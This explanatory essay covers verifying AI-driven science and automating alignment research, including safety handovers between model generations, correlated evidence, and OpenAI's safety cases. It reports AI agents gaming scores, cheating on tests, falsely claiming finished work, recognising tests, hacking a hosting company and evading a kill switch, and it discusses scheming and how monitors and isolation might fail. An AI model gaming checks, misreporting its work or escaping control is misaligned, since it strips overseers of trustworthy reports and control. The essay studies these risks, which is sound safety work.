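Random measurement errors can still mislead people who pick the best result. In another of ARIA's tests, agents mix 40 compounds to make a good material and receive a slightly inaccurate reading after each attempt. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 equally good materials, and its readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest reading will be about 16 points too high on average. Measuring that material again corrects this, since the second reading is as likely to be too low as too high. In training, such errors slow the model down but don't consistently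 push it towards false claims.

If a reward contains systematic errors, training can reinforce them. Had A-Lab's software supplied the reward, a model would have received full reward for recipes that produced already known compounds with the expected X-ray diffraction peaks, and training would have encouraged it to propose more of them. A model rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have learned to design drugs like encainide, which suppressed them but increased deaths among heart attack patients. Agents may also find ways to score well without doing the research. Rowstron and Chadha report that some of their agents looked for records of earlier runs when they could access them, so the team had to block access.

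Developers can guard against this by keeping a different measurement out of training, preferably one that another laboratory carries out, because an outside test can expose a fault in the developer's own instruments. Anthropic had an outside company, Adaptyv Bio, test proteins that Claude had designed to stick to particular targets. In an account it worked on with Anthropic, Adaptyv Bio says the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks.

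Rewarding AI models for matching measurements may also do little to encourage new theories. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that Einstein had almost no error to correct, because Newton's physics already fitted the measurements extremely well. A system trained to reduce errors would have explained Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, as astronomers did. The observations of starlight bending near the sun that favoured Einstein's theory came years after he proposed it.

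### Trusting what works

Optimists can point out that people have long relied on treatments they didn't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they work. If doctors had rejected every treatment they couldn't explain, many patients would have suffered needlessly.

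Instruments offer an even closer comparison. When Galileo showed his telescope to the rulers of Venice in 1609, nobody had a satisfactory theory of how it worked. But the rulers could check it by looking at a distant ship and waiting for it to arrive. That gave them some reason to believe what the telescope later showed around Jupiter, where nobody could go. Other astronomers then saw the same moons through their own telescopes. On this view, people should treat an AI model as an instrument and use experiments to learn when it is reliable, as they have begun to do with AlphaFold's confidence scores.

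The comparison works best for AlphaFold, which learned mainly from experimental structures. Human raters did not reward it for agreeing with them, so there is less reason to expect it to predict their opinions instead of the truth. A general-purpose language model has also trained on human approval, so a good record on proteins is weaker evidence that its other claims are true.

### Too rare, too slow or too dangerous

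Aspirin also illustrates what long experience can miss. Only around 1980, some eighty years after it went on sale, did studies link it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. Ordinary trials are far too small to find effects like this. If a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 3,000 people who take it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3000} \approx 26\%$$

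A trial would need about 30,000 people taking the drug to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and a single case probably wouldn't lead anyone to blame it.

Other answers take decades. Researchers needed about twenty years to understand CRISPR and almost twenty more to produce the first drug based on it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR*. Bonnie Berger, a computational biologist at MIT, says in the same article that scientists find interesting patterns in DNA fairly often and that the bottleneck is working out what they do.

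Faster models make this bottleneck worse. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that checking results is more complex and expensive in the life sciences than in fields such as mathematics. Claude's agents needed less than a day to reduce 3,500 candidate enzymes to 20, and the announced experiments covered one system. A person or a model has to choose which proposals to test. If experts choose the ones they find plausible given their current beliefs, a true proposal that sounds absurd may wait years for a test. Laboratories could reserve part of their budget for proposals picked at random, which would also show how often the experts' first impressions are wrong.

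Some predictions made by AI models are too dangerous to test directly. Suppose a model predicts that a certain mutation would let a deadly bird flu spread between people, or that a new chemical sprayed into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet without disrupting the monsoon. Testing the first prediction directly could start an epidemic, and testing the second at full scale could disrupt the monsoon. Scientists can instead study the mutation in a weakened virus, or release a few kilograms of the chemical and measure what happens, but they then have to rely on existing theory to predict how the dangerous virus or the whole atmosphere would behave.

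## Checking whether the next model is safe

A claim that a new AI model is safe is another prediction that people can't fully test without risking the harm they want to avoid. Developers have to use safer experiments to infer how the model would behave, and AI systems carry out a growing share of those experiments. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that this could leave researchers confident that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them.

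### From indirect evidence to an approval

The plan they examine is a step-by-step handover. Developers use the current model, Agent N, alongside human researchers to study its more capable successor, Agent N+1. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment could be a formal document or one person's considered opinion. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1 and use it to help assess Agent N+2.

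Bowkis and colleagues focus on one way this plan can fail, which is that the research looks convincing but contains errors that nobody notices. They set aside the possibilities that an early agent is already scheming and sabotages the research, or that nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe.

Their first premise is that nobody can measure safety directly. Researchers instead test a model's honesty, study weaker models they trained to misbehave, or look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge what these results imply about a more capable model in real use.

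The second premise is that people make systematic mistakes in this kind of judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues call a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise buses in photographs, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph show a bus. As evidence that research judgements are different, Bowkis and colleagues point to cases in which a whole field made the same mistake, such as physicists' long belief in the aether.

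The third premise is that the errors that survive review are the ones reviewers tend to miss, because reviewers remove the errors they notice. Training on human feedback makes this worse, because it rewards an agent for research that reviewers accept. An assessment could therefore pass many reviews and still be wrong.

The argument shows that an assessment can be wrong even if reviewers approve it, but not how likely that is. Reviewers can also approve human research that is wrong. To show that automation increases the danger, Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to think that AI-made errors are harder to find than human ones.

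### Why AI mistakes might be harder to spot

Another reason is that AI systems may make mistakes no human researcher would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who has never seen a colleague do this may not think to look for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, which could reveal a test in ways no reviewer would check.

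Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and reviewers in a hurry miss more errors. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Later, agents may support their conclusions with concepts that people don't have, and then a reviewer couldn't find an error even with unlimited time. If agents also design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that tries to improve results on it.

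Current models give false reports of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These tasks invite cheating, so the rates for ordinary research should be lower. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily, but they predict that this will become harder as agents take on work that is more difficult to check.

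### Ten papers or one

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each of which provides evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Suppose that the reviewers start from even odds and that each paper favours "safe" by 3 to 1. If the papers are independent, the reviewers can multiply the odds:

$$3^{10} : 1 = 59{,}049 : 1$$

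The remaining risk is about 0.002%. But all ten papers might rest on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how a model acquires its character in training. If that makes them succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one paper. The odds are then 3 to 1 and the risk is 25%, nearly 15,000 times higher.

Even a small suspicion that the papers share an assumption matters a great deal. Say that each paper would favour "safe" 75% of the time if the model were safe and 25% of the time if it weren't. The reviewers are 99% sure that the papers are independent, and they give a 1% chance to a shared assumption that forces all ten to agree. The risk is then

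$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.25^{10} + 0.01 \times 0.25}{0.99 \times (0.25^{10} + 0.75^{10}) + 0.01 \times (0.25 + 0.75)} \approx 3.8\%$$

This is more than 2,000 times the risk for papers that are certain to be independent. Even if the model were safe, ten independent papers would all favour "safe" only about 6% of the time, so their agreement is a sign that they may not be independent.

Researchers can easily spot some connections, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others are harder to see, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, if Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

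Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick out a few key papers. This would leave fewer connections to work out, but people would have to trust the agent's choice. Safety engineers in other industries have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These may help, though only with connections somebody has thought of.

Debate and similar methods don't yet solve the problem either. They break a question into smaller ones, usually on the assumption that the answers are easy to combine. Here, each answer is a probability, and people could get every one right and still combine them wrongly. Some of the smaller questions also remain matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to a stronger one.

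### When an approval can't be taken back

In many sciences, researchers can correct a mistaken theory by running more experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers have no equally safe way to learn from their mistakes. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous model and might not see clear evidence of the error until a catastrophe occurs.

The risk also accumulates over a series of handovers. Suppose each approval has a 95% chance of being right, provided that the earlier ones were. The chance that ten in a row are right is

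$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

After one wrong approval, a scheming agent would be helping to assess its successor, so the later figures would probably be worse than 95%.

So far, developers have been able to correct some mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when a limited group of employees used it. The company's earlier tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It regards this as evidence for releasing models gradually and learning from the results.

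David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left over this approach. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his argument that fixing problems after they emerge practically guarantees failures, and that losing control of an AI system could be irreversible. He cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a later one in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

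OpenAI's example supports trial and error when people can see a failure and still stop the model. Scheming is a harder case because a scheming model would try to behave well while people were watching and could stop it.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

AI agents have made progress on safety problems that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five tests.

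On each test, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement they achieved, much like the PGR in weak-to-strong experiments. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

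For each of the ten faults, the highest-scoring method reduced the fault and also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents had only one test to improve on, instead of several, their methods did not generalise.

The agents also did better than human researchers, although the comparison favoured the agents. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose training methods for seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours for an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents beat the best human idea for each fault after 6.4 hours on average. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck.

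Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the successes they reported came from detected cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, made the final decision on suspected cases, so it may have shared their blind spots.

These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, who were writing about problems without a reliable score. Chen and colleagues cite that paper and say that success on measurable faults may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. People chose the ten faults and the tests for them. A fault that nobody has thought of has no test, so agents have no score to improve.

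One experiment came closer to a handover. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it chose them to raise the score on this kind of audit, which makes the 65% weaker evidence of safety. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

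### Research questions without a score

The same model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

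The reviewers scored one AI-written paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including large literature reviews and hundreds of hours of computation, and the reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and they rarely went back to reconsider. Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

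One question was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake would be dangerous in a safety assessment, where much of the evidence is a failure to find something. Researchers look for signs of scheming in several ways, find none and have to decide how much that proves.

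The agents had also asked AI reviewers for criticism. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

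For now, this is somewhat reassuring about undetected errors. The papers did not fool their reviewers, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent the results. But these reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and most AI-written papers will get far less attention if agents produce thousands of them.

The study includes only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. The only ground truth is expert opinion, so the reviews show whether the research convinced specialists, not whether those specialists would have noticed a well-hidden mistake.

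### Leike's case for a gradual handover

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. In early 2025, he was worried because some early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests or lied often. By the end of that year, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did much better in automated audits, where one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Simple changes to the training data had often been enough to achieve this.

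Leike calls this progress "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He says his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard fuzzy tasks. But he thinks people don't have to solve the problem for extremely capable models themselves. They need to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Researchers should be able to check the model's work, since it is in their own field, and the model could then help align its successors. If human researchers could eventually find a solution, so could a model with the same ability.

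Bowkis and colleagues would reply that people can read research and still misjudge it, as many geologists did when they read Wegener's book and rejected continental drift. Leike would reply that the model only has to match human researchers, who already make such mistakes. They therefore disagree largely about whether AI-written research will contain more undetected errors than human research of the same quality, and neither essay measures this.

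Leike suggests that AI researchers make up for poor judgement by trying a great many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. This would catch results due to chance, but a reader commenting on the essay points out that it would do less about errors that every copy of a model makes. The reader argues that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. The researchers also use judgement in every part of the work, including choosing which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't check it separately.

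Leike's evidence of progress comes mainly from 2025, and improvement since then has not been steady. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's checks caught these faults, and the company cancelled the release. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

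### What OpenAI proposes to require

Developers have begun to ask for a safety argument before training as well as before release. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on its most advanced models.

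OpenAI says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can be deadly. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

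The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from a Chinese technology site, explains who would approve a run. Software can carry out some of these checks, but each one still leaves something for people to decide:

| Proposed requirement | What software can do | What people have to judge |
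|---|---|---|
| Clean up the training tasks | AI agents look for tasks that reward cheating | Whether the agents have missed an important kind of cheating |
| Track whether the model recognises tests | Block the run when recognition passes a set limit | What the limit should be, and what good behaviour below it proves |
| Monitor the model during training | Pause the run if nobody responds to a serious alert in time | Whether an alert is a false alarm |
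| Get approval from senior staff | Keep a record of the decision | Whether the whole argument is good enough |

The last judgement is the overall safety assessment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Several senior people would review the case, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. A veto is safer than a majority vote because one person who sees a problem can stop the training, but it doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to look for faults.

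OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the model and isolating it from the internet, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. People can test isolation more directly than they can test a model's intentions, and OpenAI tests it by having its strongest models try to break out. But a model needs more access to be useful, and OpenAI says that alignment becomes increasingly important at that stage.

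In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about subversion, its term for models secretly working against their developers: that training did not encourage it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

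These claims are a real example of correlated evidence. Suppose Apollo finds no attempted subversion in the records of internal use. This is good evidence that there was none if monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Otherwise, the records would look much the same whether or not a model had tried.
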